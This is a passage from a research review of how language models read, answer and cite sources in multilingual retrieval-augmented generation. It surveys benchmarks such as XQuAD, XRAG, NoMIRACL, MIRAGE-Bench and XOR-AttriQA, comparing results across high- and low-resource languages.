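Lu and colleagues did not split the citation results by language, so they do not show whether citations are worse for Yoruba than for French, though the lower evidence recall in the low-resource languages makes this likely. Cases in which an agent had a listed document and cited something else could reflect a preference for citing English, but such cases also make up 43% of GPT-OSS-120B's failures in the original setting, where every document is in English.

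## Reading the passages and staying within them

Retrieval caused most of the low-resource loss in XBCP, but its agents read English questions and wrote English answers. To answer a question asked in Yoruba, a model must understand a passage, often in another language, and then write a Yoruba answer that adds nothing to what the passage says. A model that understands the passage may still fail to write such an answer.

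### Understanding a passage and answering from it

To separate the two abilities, Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2025), in *On the Consistency of Multilingual Context Utilization in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, gave models a "gold" passage, meaning one that contains the answer, and varied its language. They tested four small open models (Aya-Expanse-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B) on three datasets that together cover 48 languages:

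- **XQuAD** has 1,190 questions in 12 languages. Each question comes with one passage that contains the answer word for word, and the same passage exists in all 12 languages.
- **MKQA** supplied 5,951 general-knowledge questions in 24 languages, with passages retrieved from Wikipedia.
- **Global-MMLU** supplied 4,136 exam questions in 42 languages, also with Wikipedia passages. The models answered these once with four options to choose from and once without.

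The two versions of Global-MMLU provide the most useful comparison. In the multiple-choice version, the model only has to output a letter, so it can succeed without writing in the user's language.

Qi and colleagues counted a written answer as correct if it contained the exact reference answer in the language of the question, and they counted right answers in the wrong language separately. The table shows the four models' results in per cent, averaged over all question languages. The last column applies when the passage is in another language, and its answers are not included in the column before it.

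| Task | No passage | Passage in the question's language | Passage in another language | Right answer, wrong language |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XQuAD | 9.6 | 66.6 | 31.9 | 10.2 |
| MKQA | 41.6 | 67.6 | 57.0 | 8.1 |
| Global-MMLU, written answer | 26.5 | 47.4 | 30.7 | 6.9 |
| Global-MMLU, four options | 49.2 | 56.0 | 55.8 | – |

The language of the passage made almost no difference when the models answered by choosing a letter. When they had to write the answer, their scores fell by 17 points on Global-MMLU and 35 on XQuAD if the passage was in another language. Qi and colleagues conclude that the models understand foreign-language passages well but often fail to write a proper answer in the user's language.

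The scoring exaggerates the second problem. The model can copy the expected words from a passage in the question's language, but with a passage in another language it has to translate them and match the reference answer's wording. Qi and colleagues checked 40 Spanish and Chinese questions that Aya had answered correctly only with a passage in the question's language. In most cases, its answer from the foreign-language passage was right but worded differently from the reference. For example, one Spanish reference answer used *lengua* for "language", and Aya scored zero for writing *idioma*, which means the same.

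The evidence for good understanding also has weaknesses. Adding a passage raised the multiple-choice scores by only about 7 points, so the passage's language had little room to affect them. Passages counted as gold because they contained the answer's words, so some may not have answered the question. The two passage columns also cover different questions. Yoruba Wikipedia supplied gold passages for only 389 of the 4,136 Global-MMLU questions, while other languages supplied them for 4,129.

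Results in some low-resource languages are much worse than the averages. The next table gives multiple-choice accuracy (%) with a gold passage in the same language as the question. Guessing would score 25%.

| Question language | Aya | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 77.3 | 76.6 | 83.3 | 84.3 |
| Swahili | 39.8 | 37.0 | 57.4 | 37.2 |
| Shona | 22.6 | 23.0 | 44.2 | 21.0 |
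| Yoruba | 19.8 | 25.0 | 38.7 | 19.2 |
| Amharic | 5.9 | 5.5 | 45.4 | 25.0 |

In Shona, Yoruba and Amharic, three of the four models did no better than guessing. Passages in other languages barely helped because these models could not do the task at all, so the results don't show how well they read Yoruba or Amharic.

Two of the Amharic scores are so far below 25% that the models probably often failed to return a valid letter. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026), a study of how models reason in different languages, found a similar problem. Across four models, the share of valid outputs fell from 97% in English to 35% in Yoruba, mostly because two of the models rarely produced both the reasoning and the marked final answer that the test required. A low score in these languages can therefore come from misreading the instructions or the question, as well as the passage.

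### Whether the passage affects the answer

The models got 42% of MKQA questions right from training alone. To look for signs that Aya was using the passage, Qi and colleagues applied MIRAGE. For each token of an answer, MIRAGE compares the model's next-token probabilities with and without the passage in the prompt, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. If the divergence exceeds a threshold for at least one token, the answer counts as sensitive to the passage.

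Depending on the threshold, 95% to 98% of answers on XQuAD were sensitive to passages in the question's language, and 98% to 99% to passages in other languages. On MKQA, both figures were 100%. Aya was clearly not ignoring passages in other languages. But a passage that the model misreads also changes the probabilities, so the test cannot show that Aya understood the passages it used.

Real systems retrieve several passages, and some will be distractors, which are about the right subject but don't contain the answer. On MKQA, counting right answers in any language, Aya scored 71.1% when given one foreign-language passage containing the answer. Adding three distractors cut this to 47.7% if they were in foreign languages and 47.0% if they were in the question's language. Aya scored 41.4% with no passages, so the distractors removed most of the benefit of the right passage. The distractors'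 language mattered more for Qwen, which scored 53.8% when they were in foreign languages and 49.6% when they were in the question's language.

Several good passages in other languages can be better than one in the question's language. Aya reached 77.7% with three foreign-language gold passages and 73.6% with a single gold passage in the question's language. This matters for languages with small Wikipedias, which often lack the relevant passage.

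Jang and colleagues ran a similar test in *MLAIRE*, using XQuAD's 12 languages. They gave Qwen2.5-7B each gold passage either in English or in the language of the question. For non-English questions, the English passages led to substantially lower accuracy and more answers in the wrong language. The comparison is useful because English is the foreign language a real system is most likely to retrieve. But it adds limited independent support, because Qi and colleagues also used this model and dataset. It also relies on exact matching, so it has the same problem with wording.

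### Combining facts across languages

Finding one fact in one passage is fairly easy. *XRAG* (Liu, Trenous and colleagues, 2025) tests a harder task, with questions that each need two news articles. One question is whether the United States or Germany won its first gold medal earlier at the 2024 Olympics. A German article reports a German swimmer's win on 27 July, and an English one says the first American gold came in the last swimming race of that day. The model has to connect the two and ignore six other articles on related subjects.

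The articles date from June to November 2024, so the five models tested could not have learned most of the answers in training. Without documents, GPT-4o answered 6% of the questions correctly. A panel of three language models judged the answers by majority vote, so a correct answer did not have to match the reference wording exactly. An answer in the wrong language counted as incorrect.

In one setting, all the articles were in English and only the language of the question and answer changed. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

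| Model | English | German | Spanish | Chinese | Arabic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 62.4 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 54.7 | 54.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 42.8 | 37.4 | 40.1 | 37.6 | 38.5 |
| Mistral-large | 43.3 | 36.5 | 39.5 | 30.6 | 18.9 |
| Command-R+ | 45.7 | 39.8 | 41.2 | 34.3 | 33.8 |
| Nova Pro | 54.0 | 44.8 | 49.3 | 37.3 | 34.3 |

Every model did worse when the question was not in English, although the evidence was the same. GPT-4o lost 6 to 8 points in each language, while Mistral-large lost more than half of its correct answers in Arabic. GPT-4o may lead partly because it generated the questions.

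In the other setting, half the articles were in the user's language and half in English. GPT-4o averaged 57.6%, compared with 61.6% when everything was in English. Liu and colleagues then changed one part at a time to English to find what caused the four-point drop. Switching the question and answer recovered 0.7 points, translating the non-English supporting article recovered another 2.9, and translating the distractors recovered the last 0.4.

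Most of the loss in this setting came from reading, which seems to contradict Qi and colleagues. The most likely explanation is that the tasks differ in difficulty, since a model that can find an answer in a foreign-language passage may still have trouble comparing two facts in different languages. XBCP's oracle results are consistent with this, as accuracy fell when the evidence was not in English.

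The effects in *XRAG* are small, though. Each language had 300 questions, and GPT-4o's score on the Spanish set fell by more than three points when the questions changed to English, which suggests that differences of this size can arise by chance. All five models are from 2024 or earlier. None of the four non-English languages is low-resource, so the study gives no estimate for questions in a language like Yoruba.

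### Answers in the wrong language

*ReCoVeR the Target Language* (2025) defines language confusion as answering in a language other than the one the user explicitly or implicitly asked for, or switching languages partway through an answer. In a RAG system, the retrieved passages can trigger it. All five models in *XRAG* sometimes answered German or Chinese questions in English when all the articles were in English, but they rarely did so when some were in the user's language.

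Li, Xu and Xie (2025) studied the problem more closely in *Language Drift in Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, using Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They translated questions, passages, instructions and worked examples into English, Chinese, Arabic and Russian, then changed only the language of the passages. In one test with Chinese questions, 92.0% of answers were in Chinese when the passages were also in Chinese. With English passages, the share fell to 68.4%, even though the prompt asked for Chinese.

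Adding worked examples to the prompt made the answers more accurate but increased language drift. When the models drifted, they mostly wrote in English, even if the passages were in Arabic or Russian. Li and colleagues suggest that English words are so common in training that models default to them when the choice of language is uncertain.

Models sometimes drift away from English instead of toward it, and the direction seems to depend on the model. When Aya answered English questions from non-English passages in Qi and colleagues' XQuAD test, it gave the right answer in English 24% of the time and in another language 50% of the time. Llama-3.2-3B behaved similarly. Gemma and Qwen gave the right answer in the wrong language no more than 5% of the time.

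Tests can score a correct answer in the wrong language as if it were a factual error. Suppose a Swahili speaker asks what causes rice blast, and the reference answer is *kuvu* ("fungus"). A model that answers "a fungus" in English scores zero, as does a model that incorrectly answers *wadudu* ("insects"). The English answer is true, and may be grounded and correctly cited, but someone who reads only Swahili cannot use it. A developer who sees only the score cannot tell whether to improve the model's reading or its control of the output language.

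Li and colleagues estimated the size of this effect by translating the drifted answers back into the language of the question and scoring them again with ROUGE. ROUGE measures how many words or phrases an answer shares with the reference answer. Llama's score rose from 0.182 to 0.263 for Chinese questions with English passages, and from 0.333 to 0.388 for Russian questions.

They conclude that the drift comes from the writing stage and not from a failure to understand. This is only partly convincing, because some of the answers in the wrong language are also incorrect. When GPT-4o compared the meaning of the answers with the references, it found a match in 42% to 63% of cases, depending on the model and languages, so many answers were wrong regardless of the language they were written in. In a classification of the drifted answers, more than half differed from the reference in how they wrote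 a name, which can be harmless. Another 17% to 31% answered a slightly different question, for example by being too general or too specific.

Newer models still have this problem. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) tested models on questions in Indonesian, Korean, Thai, Vietnamese and Japanese with English passages, and reported language drift and unreliable use of the evidence as clear failures.

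### Claims that the passage does not contain

A model can interpret a passage correctly, answer in the right language and still add information that isn't in the passage. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (Thoresen and Smart, 2026) calls this a faithfulness hallucination and distinguishes it from a factuality hallucination, which is a false statement about the world.

Many multilingual hallucination studies are closed-book, meaning that the model gets a question but no documents. They measure what a model learned in training, so they cannot measure grounding. A model that scores poorly on a closed-book test can still answer many of the same questions from a document. Gemma, for example, correctly answered 5% of the Greek questions in XQuAD without a passage and 65% with a Greek one.

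Thoresen and Smart's benchmark, MultiWikiQHalluA, tests faithfulness with questions whose answers appear word for word in a Wikipedia article in the same language, so no translation is involved. To detect unsupported text, they had GPT-5-mini rewrite correct answers with mostly subtle errors in facts, dates or numbers, and mark every part it changed. They labeled tokens in the changed parts "unsupported" and all others "supported", then trained a small classifier on the correct and altered answers to label each token of a new answer.

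The training data cover 215 languages and the classifiers cover 30 European ones, but the published hallucination rates cover only English, German, Danish and Icelandic. Five models answered the same 1,000 test questions in each language. The table shows the percentage of answers with at least one unsupported token and, in brackets, the percentage of all tokens that the classifier labelled unsupported.

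| Language | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-14B | Gemma-3-12B | Cogito-Qwen-32B | Cogito-Llama-70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 7 (3) | 2 (1) | 3 (2) | 1 (1) | 3 (2) |
| German | 17 (9) | 4 (3) | 6 (5) | 6 (5) | 6 (5) |
| Danish | 52 (17) | 12 (8) | 13 (8) | 9 (7) | 8 (7) |
| Icelandic | 60 (36) | 26 (17) | 27 (20) | 18 (18) | 19 (15) |

Every model produced unsupported text least often in English and most often in Icelandic. Larger models did better in Danish and Icelandic, but even the best of them had unsupported text in nearly one in five Icelandic answers, compared with 1% to 3% of English answers.

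Some of this gap may come from the classifier. Thoresen and Smart warn that it may wrongly flag supported text more often in lower-resource languages, where the training data are less reliable. Detection can be harder in such languages. *MultiHaluDet* (2026) tested another detector in English, French, Bangla and Amharic and found that it performed worst in Amharic.

Tokenization could widen the gap further, because lower-resource languages tend to need more tokens for the same sentence. If the classifier wrongly flagged 2% of tokens at random, it would flag about 10% of five-token answers and 18% of ten-token answers. Real errors are not independent, but the calculation shows how two equally faithful answers could be flagged at different rates. The 60% figure for the smallest model is too large for this to explain fully, but the true rate for the larger models in Icelandic is much less certain.

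Icelandic also has far more available text than Wolof or Yoruba. The pattern across the four languages suggests that rates would be even higher in those two, but the benchmark does not include either one.

### Knowing when the passages hold no answer

When the retriever finds nothing useful, the model should abstain by saying that the passages do not contain the answer. *Knowing When You Don't Know* (Thakur, Bonifacio and colleagues, 2023) tested this in 18 languages, including Swahili and Yoruba, with a dataset called NoMIRACL.

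Native speakers wrote questions after reading a short extract from Wikipedia. A retriever then fetched up to ten passages in the same language for each question, and the speakers judged whether each passage was relevant. The *relevant subset* contains questions with at least one passage that has the answer, and the *non-relevant subset* contains questions with none. One question in the non-relevant subset is what the AC button on a calculator stands for. The retriever found the Wikipedia article on calculators, but the article does not mention the button.

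The models had to reply either "Yes, answer is present" or "I don't know". This gives two error rates:

- hallucination rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of unanswerable questions for which the model said yes;
- error rate = FN / (FN + TP), the share of answerable questions for which the model said it did not know.

Here TP and FP are the numbers of correct and incorrect "yes" replies, and TN and FN are those of correct and incorrect "I don't know" replies. "Hallucination" has a narrow meaning in this test because the model only has to indicate that an answer exists, not write it.

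Neither rate means much without the other. A model that always answers yes has an error rate of zero and a hallucination rate of 100%, and a model that always abstains has the reverse. Other models effectively have a confidence threshold for answering yes, and lowering it reduces the error rate but raises the hallucination rate.

In results from 2023 and 2024, Llama-2 and Orca-2 answered yes to more than 80% of unanswerable questions. Mixtral did so for only 17%, but it missed the answer in more than 40% of answerable ones. GPT-4 had the best balance, with a hallucination rate of 35.5% and a low error rate. These models are now several generations old, so their scores are of historical interest.

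The trade-off is still relevant, and an experiment with different prompts for Mistral-7B shows how it works. The last column of the table subtracts one of the other two from the other. It is the percentage of answerable questions to which the model answered yes, minus the percentage of unanswerable questions to which it answered yes. A perfect model would score 100, and a model whose replies are unrelated to the passages would score 0.

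| Prompt | Hallucination rate | Error rate | Difference in "yes" replies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 40.0 | 25.5 | 34.5 |
| Tells the model that it is an evaluator | 48.7 | 19.2 | 32.1 |
| Repeats the instructions at the end | 55.9 | 10.3 | 33.8 |
| Asks for an explanation first | 30.3 | 33.8 | 35.9 |

The prompts changed both error rates by more than 20 points, but the last column stayed between 32 and 36. On average, they changed how often Mistral-7B answered yes but did not make it better at telling the two kinds of question apart. Extra training did not solve the problem either. Thakur and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on other NoMIRACL questions, which cut its error rate from 45.3% to 34.7% but raised its hallucination rate from 26.8% to 44.7%. The same training raised both rates for Mistral-7B.

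Across the models, hallucination rates were lowest in Swahili and Yoruba. Thakur and colleagues suggest that small Wikipedias make the task easier because, when there is no good passage, the retriever returns something obviously irrelevant. Mistral-7B's results with the original prompt suggest another explanation.

| Language | Hallucination rate | Error rate | Difference in "yes" replies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
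| English | 42.8 | 8.0 | 49.2 |
| Swahili | 14.8 | 57.6 | 27.6 |
| Yoruba | 23.6 | 50.0 | 26.4 |
| Bengali | 63.2 | 20.4 | 16.4 |
| Telugu | 74.0 | 17.6 | 8.4 |

In Swahili, Mistral-7B rarely claimed to find an answer that was not in the passages, but it also missed more than half of the answers that were. It said "I don't know" to most questions, answerable or not. The last column is much lower for Swahili than for English, so easier passages cannot be the whole explanation, since they would have made it higher. In Telugu, by contrast, the model said yes to most questions whether or not the passages answered them. Hallucination rates alone would make Swahili look like the safest of the five languages, when the model was mostly failing to use its sources.

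Both kinds of mistake still occur in newer work. *MTRACE* (2025) describes a multilingual RAG system that requires every claim to come from a retrieved extract. In a test, the system declined all 10 unanswerable questions, but also 18 of the 40 answerable ones. *MARO* (2026), a study of question answering over Korean policy reports, cites RefusalBench, a 2026 benchmark in which models answering from documents were often overconfident or too cautious. According to *MARO*, giving a model a search tool can also make it less likely to abstain on unanswerable questions.

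Abstention differs from refusing a question for safety reasons. *HealMed* (2026) counted explicit refusals to open-ended medical questions in nine languages. GPT-4o refused 2.0% of questions in Zulu, 1.5% in Swahili and none in English, while GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% overall. Those refusals may reflect company policy, and are a poor measure of whether a model detects that its evidence is missing.

Most evidence on how newer models abstain in different languages comes from outside RAG. *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026) gave models solvable and unsolvable maths problems in English, French and Greek. Every model abstained more when the prompt warned that some problems might be unsolvable. With this prompt, Gemma-4-31B and two Qwen3 models caught unsolvable problems about equally often in all three languages, but they wrongly rejected more solvable ones in French and Greek than in English. If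 RAG systems behave the same way, an instruction to answer only when the passages contain the answer would block more good answers in Greek than in English.

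## Citations when the question and the sources are in the same language

Published citation scores vary widely between languages even when the question and the sources are in the same language, and how the languages rank depends on which answers the researchers count. This arrangement ought to be the easiest for citations, because the model has nothing to translate and the reader can check the source.

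### Ratings from speakers of five languages

Muller and colleagues were the first to measure how well passages support the answers of a question-answering system that works across languages. They ran CORA on 1,253 questions in Bengali, Finnish, Japanese, Russian and Telugu, and paired each answer with the passages CORA took as input. Three raters judged each pair using the AIS test, and the majority decided. Some raters worked in the language of the question and others in English. Together they judged about 10,000 pairs, which form the XOR-AttriQA dataset. The results below use the ratings made in the language of the question, which are closer to what a user would experience.

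CORA does not cite sources, so Muller and colleagues checked whether *any* passage in the prompt supported the answer. This gives the upper limit for any method of choosing citations from the prompt. They also checked whether the retriever's top-ranked passage supported the answer, which shows how well the system would do if it always cited that passage.

CORA searches Wikipedia in many languages, but this is mostly a test of sources in the user's own language. About half of the passages it retrieved for Bengali questions were in English, but only 3.3% of Bengali answers depended on an English passage for support, as did 0.3% of Telugu answers.

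The table gives the percentage of answers that a passage supported. "Matching" answers are identical to the reference answer.

| Language | Questions | Matching answers, any passage | Other answers, any passage | All answers, any passage | All answers, top passage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bengali | 396 | 67.3 | 40.5 | 45.6 | 27.9 |
| Finnish | 202 | 80.4 | 39.6 | 50.9 | 38.7 |
| Japanese | 146 | 53.1 | 23.7 | 37.3 | 11.8 |
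| Russian | 186 | 67.5 | 37.9 | 40.9 | 27.5 |
| Telugu | 323 | 93.1 | 19.2 | 31.7 | 23.3 |

Telugu has the highest share of answers supported by the passages if only answers that match the reference count, but the lowest if all answers count, because CORA rarely gave the reference answer in Telugu. The percentages are consistent with 58 matching answers out of 323 (18%) in Telugu, compared with 49 out of 146 (34%) in Japanese. Nearly all the matching Telugu answers were supported by a passage CORA had read, but fewer than one in five of the other Telugu answers were.

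The figure for all answers better reflects what a Telugu speaker would get, because a user cannot tell in advance which answers are right. The figure for matching answers is more useful to a developer who wants to know whether correct answers come from the sources.

An answer that doesn't match the reference can still be acceptable. When CORA was asked in Telugu what the largest organ in the human body is, it answered "the skin", and a passage supported this, but the reference answer was "the liver". When it was asked how many people died in the Second World War, it answered "six crore" (60 million), again with a supporting passage, while the reference answer was 70 to 85 million.

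The gap between Telugu and Japanese on matching answers is about five standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The gap on all answers is little more than one standard error, and it may be smaller than published, because adding up the matching and other answers gives 33.6% for Japanese, not 37.3%, and 32.5% for Telugu. Concluding that overall results were about equally poor in the two languages is safer than concluding that they were worse in Telugu.

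The number of passages also affects the comparison, because each extra passage is another chance to find support. CORA's prompts held about twice as many passages in Japanese as in Bengali. Counting support from any passage, rather than only the top one, triples support in Japanese but less than doubles it in the other languages. If a system showed readers only its top-ranked source, Japanese would have the lowest support by a wide margin.

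### How an answer can be right without a source

CORA wrote its answers from the retrieved passages, but it sometimes gave a correct answer that none of them supported. Muller and colleagues describe several causes.

A model can give a correct answer by guessing, especially on yes/no questions. When asked in Japanese whether Karl Marx was a historian, CORA answered "yes", which matched the reference answer. But the passage described Marxism as a system of socialist thought and did not address the question.

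Guessing probably explains part of the low score for Japanese. The support rates for the two question types imply that between a third and two-thirds of the Japanese questions were yes/no questions, compared with less than a fifth in Bengali, Finnish and Russian, and none in Telugu. If CORA guessed on 60 yes/no questions, and the two answers were equally common, it would match about 30 references regardless of what the passages contained. Japanese had only about 49 matching answers, so guesses could make up a large share of them. Muller and colleagues do not split the matching answers by question type, so this explanation is likely but not demonstrated.

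Another cause is that a model can repeat a fact from its training when retrieval has failed. Newer models retain far more facts from training than CORA did, so they can probably answer more questions this way.

The third cause is a passage that is relevant but incomplete. One Bengali question asked for the mother tongue of the Marma, an ethnic group in Bangladesh. CORA answered "Burmese", which matched the reference answer. The passage came from an article on the Burmese language and covered its language family, its oldest texts and the languages that influenced it, but never mentioned the Marma. The model may have used the passage as a hint and supplied the connection to the Marma itself.

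This last kind is the hardest for a reader to notice. A citation to the article on Burmese looks reasonable at a glance because the title names the right language. It fails the AIS test because "according to this article, the Marma speak Burmese" is not true. Such cases may be more common in languages with a small Wikipedia, where the article that would have supported the claim often doesn't exist.

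### Recent models given the same evidence

In the CORA study, poor support could come from the retriever as well as the model. Choi, George and colleagues (2026) removed the retriever from the comparison in *Cross-Lingual Reusability of LLM Pipelines*. The bank BNY conducted the study to find out whether systems built in English would work in other languages. It compared Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.1, each at three settings for how much the model reasons before answering.

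The 400 questions came from Mintaka, a general-knowledge dataset with human translations into eight languages besides English. Choi and colleagues ran one English web search per question, saved the results and extracted 1,066 passages, an average of 2.7 per question. GPT-4.1 then translated the passages into the language of each question, with another model as a backup. Every model therefore received the same facts from the same sources in every language and had to cite them by number.

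To score the citations without human raters, Choi and colleagues looked for sources whose passages contained a known form of the correct answer. Their precision is the share of cited sources that met this condition, and their recall is the share of such sources that the answer cited. Unlike ALCE's scores, neither measures whether a source supports the sentence that cites it. They left out yes/no questions because the words "yes" and "no" would match almost anything.

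The table shows averages, in per cent, over all nine combinations of model and setting. Overlap is the number of sources cited in both the English answer and the other answer, divided by the number cited in either.

| Language | Answers citing every source | Precision | Recall | Overlap with English |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 44.7 | 78.2 | 69.5 | – |
| Arabic | 43.9 | 79.0 | 68.0 | 78.2 |
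| French | 45.8 | 78.1 | 68.5 | 79.0 |
| German | 43.7 | 78.6 | 67.2 | 78.8 |
| Hindi | 41.5 | 79.5 | 66.6 | 78.2 |
| Italian | 43.2 | 79.3 | 65.9 | 77.5 |
| Japanese | 45.2 | 79.0 | 66.4 | 77.2 |
| Portuguese | 46.1 | 78.8 | 68.6 | 79.3 |
| Spanish | 46.1 | 78.2 | 68.8 | 79.1 |

The scores vary little between languages. Hindi has the highest precision and one of the lower recall scores, as happens when a model cites slightly fewer sources. Italian has the lowest recall, so the small differences do not follow the amount of text in each language. None of the individual differences in recall was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The model and reasoning setting affected the selection of sources more than the language did.

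This is good evidence that the three models select sources in much the same way in these nine languages. How far this finding generalizes depends on the measure and the languages.

More than 40% of the answers cited every source available. These answers have the same precision and 100% recall in any language, so including them makes differences between languages look smaller. If precision fell by 10 points among the other answers, the average would fall by less than 6. This weakens the result, but precision varies by only 1.4 points across the nine languages, so the differences are probably no more than a few points even among the more selective answers. The 3.6-point drop in recall for Italian could mean a drop of about 6 points among the selective answers.

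The precision score also needs a baseline. A model that picked sources at random would score the share of sources that contained the answer. If that share is close to 78%, the models' citations were little better than random in any language.

The overlap figures make the models look better than they are for the same reason. If a model cited every source in both languages for the same questions, those answers overlap perfectly, and the remaining ones must overlap by about 60%. That is still well above the 33% expected from citing one source out of three at random. But Choi and colleagues did not run the English questions twice to see how much a model's citations change when the language stays the same, so some or all of the difference between languages may be ordinary variation between runs.

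The sources were translations of pages that an English search had found. A search in Hindi would return different pages, and perhaps fewer good ones. The languages include Hindi and Arabic, but none with as little text as Yoruba or Wolof. Performance can fall sharply outside the larger languages. In Qi and colleagues' tests, some models did no better than guessing in Yoruba and Amharic.

A model can also cite the right page and misreport its content. Thoresen and Smart found more unsupported text in Icelandic answers than in English ones when the source article was in the same language as the answer, although they used smaller models and an imperfect detector. Choi and colleagues' scores would not reflect such errors.

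### A benchmark in 18 languages

*MIRAGE-Bench* (Thakur, Kazi and colleagues, 2024) is the closest thing to a broad test of same-language citations. It is unrelated to the MIRAGE method that Qi and colleagues used. Thakur, Kazi and colleagues tested 19 models on 11,195 questions in 18 languages, including Bengali, Swahili, Telugu and Yoruba. Native speakers had written the questions and marked which Wikipedia passages were relevant. Each prompt contained around ten passages in the language of the question, some relevant and some not, so this test, too, starts after retrieval. The model had to explain its reasoning with numbered citations and then give the answer.

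The benchmark scores citations in two ways:

- **citation recall** is the share of the relevant passages that the answer cites;
- **support** is the average probability, according to a multilingual entailment model, that a cited passage supports its sentence.

This recall is stricter than ALCE's when sources repeat each other. Under ALCE's rule, one good passage is enough for a sentence, but here an answer loses credit for every relevant passage it leaves out.

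Thakur and colleagues report that OpenAI's models and the Llama-3 models generally scored well on both measures, while Qwen-2 and Gemma 1.1 models tended to cite too few passages. Small models such as Gemma 1.1 2B often wrote in English instead of the requested language. Most models wrote fluently except in Bengali, Telugu and Yoruba. The scores for individual languages appear only as points on charts, without numbers, so they can't be compared precisely.

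Numbers would have been hard to compare across languages anyway, because the questions differ in how many relevant passages they have. Spanish questions have an average of 4.3, English ones 2.8, and Telugu and Yoruba ones 1.2. A model that finds one relevant passage, cites it and stops would score 100% on a question with a single relevant passage and 25% on a question with four. It would appear to cite much better in Telugu than in Spanish, even though it behaved the same way in both.

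Telugu has another advantage, because almost half of its questions have no irrelevant passages for a model to cite. Only 78 suitable Telugu questions had any, so Thakur and colleagues added 72 that had none.

The benchmark also ranks the models within each language, using GPT-4o to compare pairs of answers. Command R, a model built for RAG, came fifth in Arabic and Chinese, 13th in Bengali and 14th in Swahili. This is unsurprising because its developer lists Arabic and Chinese, but not Bengali or Swahili, among its supported languages. GPT-4o judged the whole answer, so these ranks are not citation scores. They also show only how a model compares with others in the same language. The published Yoruba ranking is unusable because all its figures are identical to those in the Thai ranking, presumably because of a copying error.

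### Other evidence from African and Asian languages

Human raters have checked whether sources support generated text in African languages, though on a simpler task than retrieval-augmented generation. *TaTa* (2022) trained models to write one-sentence descriptions of tables from government reports, such as fertility rates by province. The task involves no retrieval or choice of source. The same tables exist in English, Arabic, French, Portuguese, Hausa, Igbo, Swahili and Yoruba. Raters fluent in each language applied the two stages of the AIS test to the descriptions, using the table in the same language as the source.

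The table gives results for the largest model in five of the languages, in per cent. The last column multiplies the other two.

| Language | Understandable | Supported, of the understandable | Both, of all sentences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 87 | 47 | 41 |
| French | 84 | 66 | 55 |
| Hausa | 66 | 42 | 28 |
| Igbo | 60 | 91 | 55 |
| Swahili | 83 | 79 | 66 |

As with CORA, the ranking of languages depends on the denominator. Igbo has by far the highest support rate among sentences that raters could understand, but they could not understand four in ten Igbo sentences. Swahili leads when such sentences count as failures. English is behind both languages on either measure, and it would be surprising if this reflected the model's ability.

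The model probably doesn't ground its sentences better in Igbo than in English. The raters also judged sentences that people had written for the original reports, and found support for 95% of the understandable ones in Igbo and 56% in English. Much of the difference must therefore come from the reference texts or from how strictly each group of raters applied the test. Only one rater judged each sentence, so the raters' consistency is unknown. The model is from 2022 and far weaker than current ones.

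Studies of a single language avoid the problem of comparing raters, but they cannot measure a gap between languages. *A Comparative Study of Language Models for Khmer Retrieval-Augmented Question Answering* (2026) tested five models on 200 questions in Khmer, the main language of Cambodia. Qwen3.5-9B scored highest, at 0.859 out of 1, on an automatic measure of how well the retrieved text supports the answer. That is respectable for a small model, but without the same test in English, it isn't clear whether the model would score higher in English. A different model, Qwen3-8B, was the most accurate at reproducing details such as phone numbers and legal article numbers.

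*AssameseLM-E2B* (2026) comes closer to testing citations. Its evaluation supplies numbered passages and requires a cited answer in Assamese, a language of north-eastern India, in either its own script or the Latin alphabet. Claude Opus 4.6 does all the grading. The overall score averages six measures, including faithfulness to the passages and correct refusals, so a model with weak citations can still score well overall. In *IndicRAGSuite*, Prasanjith, More and colleagues (2025) had people translate 1,000 search questions into 13 Indian languages to test retrieval and answer writing. A citation test could reuse these questions, and because they are the same in every language, it would avoid the differences in difficulty that affect MIRAGE-Bench.

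Besides testing document retrieval, *AfrIFact* measured how often embedding models placed the evidence for a health claim among their top three results. Multilingual-e5-large found 82% of the evidence in English, 59% in Swahili and 33% in Yoruba, and averaged 45% across ten African languages. AfriE5, a version adapted to African languages, averaged 46%. A system that writes the answer first and then looks for a source by comparing vectors would therefore often miss the right evidence in Yoruba, even if the answer was correct.

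### Few sources, but in a well-resourced language

Models usually know a low-resource language less well and have fewer documents to cite in it. AfriBizClaims, a benchmark about African companies, isolates the shortage of documents. For this benchmark, Gibba, Mandara and Mohamed (2026), in *Attribute or Abstain*, wrote 150 queries in English, French and Portuguese about businesses in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa, Senegal and Mozambique. "Low-resource" in the paper's full title describes the web pages rather than the languages, because the pages are often missing, outdated or inconsistent.

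One system searched the web, read the top five results, and either cited a source for each fact or left it blank. The cited page supported 98% of the system's claims in English, 97% in French and 98% in Portuguese, averaged per query. The paper calls this citation precision, but each claim has exactly one citation, so the measure is closer to ALCE's citation recall for the claims the system made. The shortage of sources showed in the facts the system left blank. For questions about named companies, it gave a supported value for 78% of the facts that a public page could have answered.

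With a strict prompt, scarce evidence led to gaps rather than bad citations. The French and Portuguese results rest on only 25 queries each, and the judge was an AI model. Gibba and colleagues tried to check the model's labels against two human annotators but report that the check failed, partly because the annotators marked as support a page that no longer existed.

Konexium, a more elaborate system founded by the paper's first author, did much worse. This agent planned its own searches and checked its results in several stages. When the user asked about one company, it often reported on others. Asked about a fictitious Nigerian agricultural firm, it returned 17 real companies, mostly consultancies and registration services. The pages it cited did support what it wrote about those companies. In a sample of 38 of its claims, precision was 97% if the page only had to support the claim, and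 50% if the claim also had to be about the right company.

ALCE's scores would not detect this error, because they are based on comparing a sentence with its source, without considering the question. When users asked the agent to find companies of a certain kind, it asked for clarification on 7 of 56 English queries and on all 28 French and Portuguese ones, where it failed to recognise the country's name.

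## Which document a model cites when its sources are in several languages

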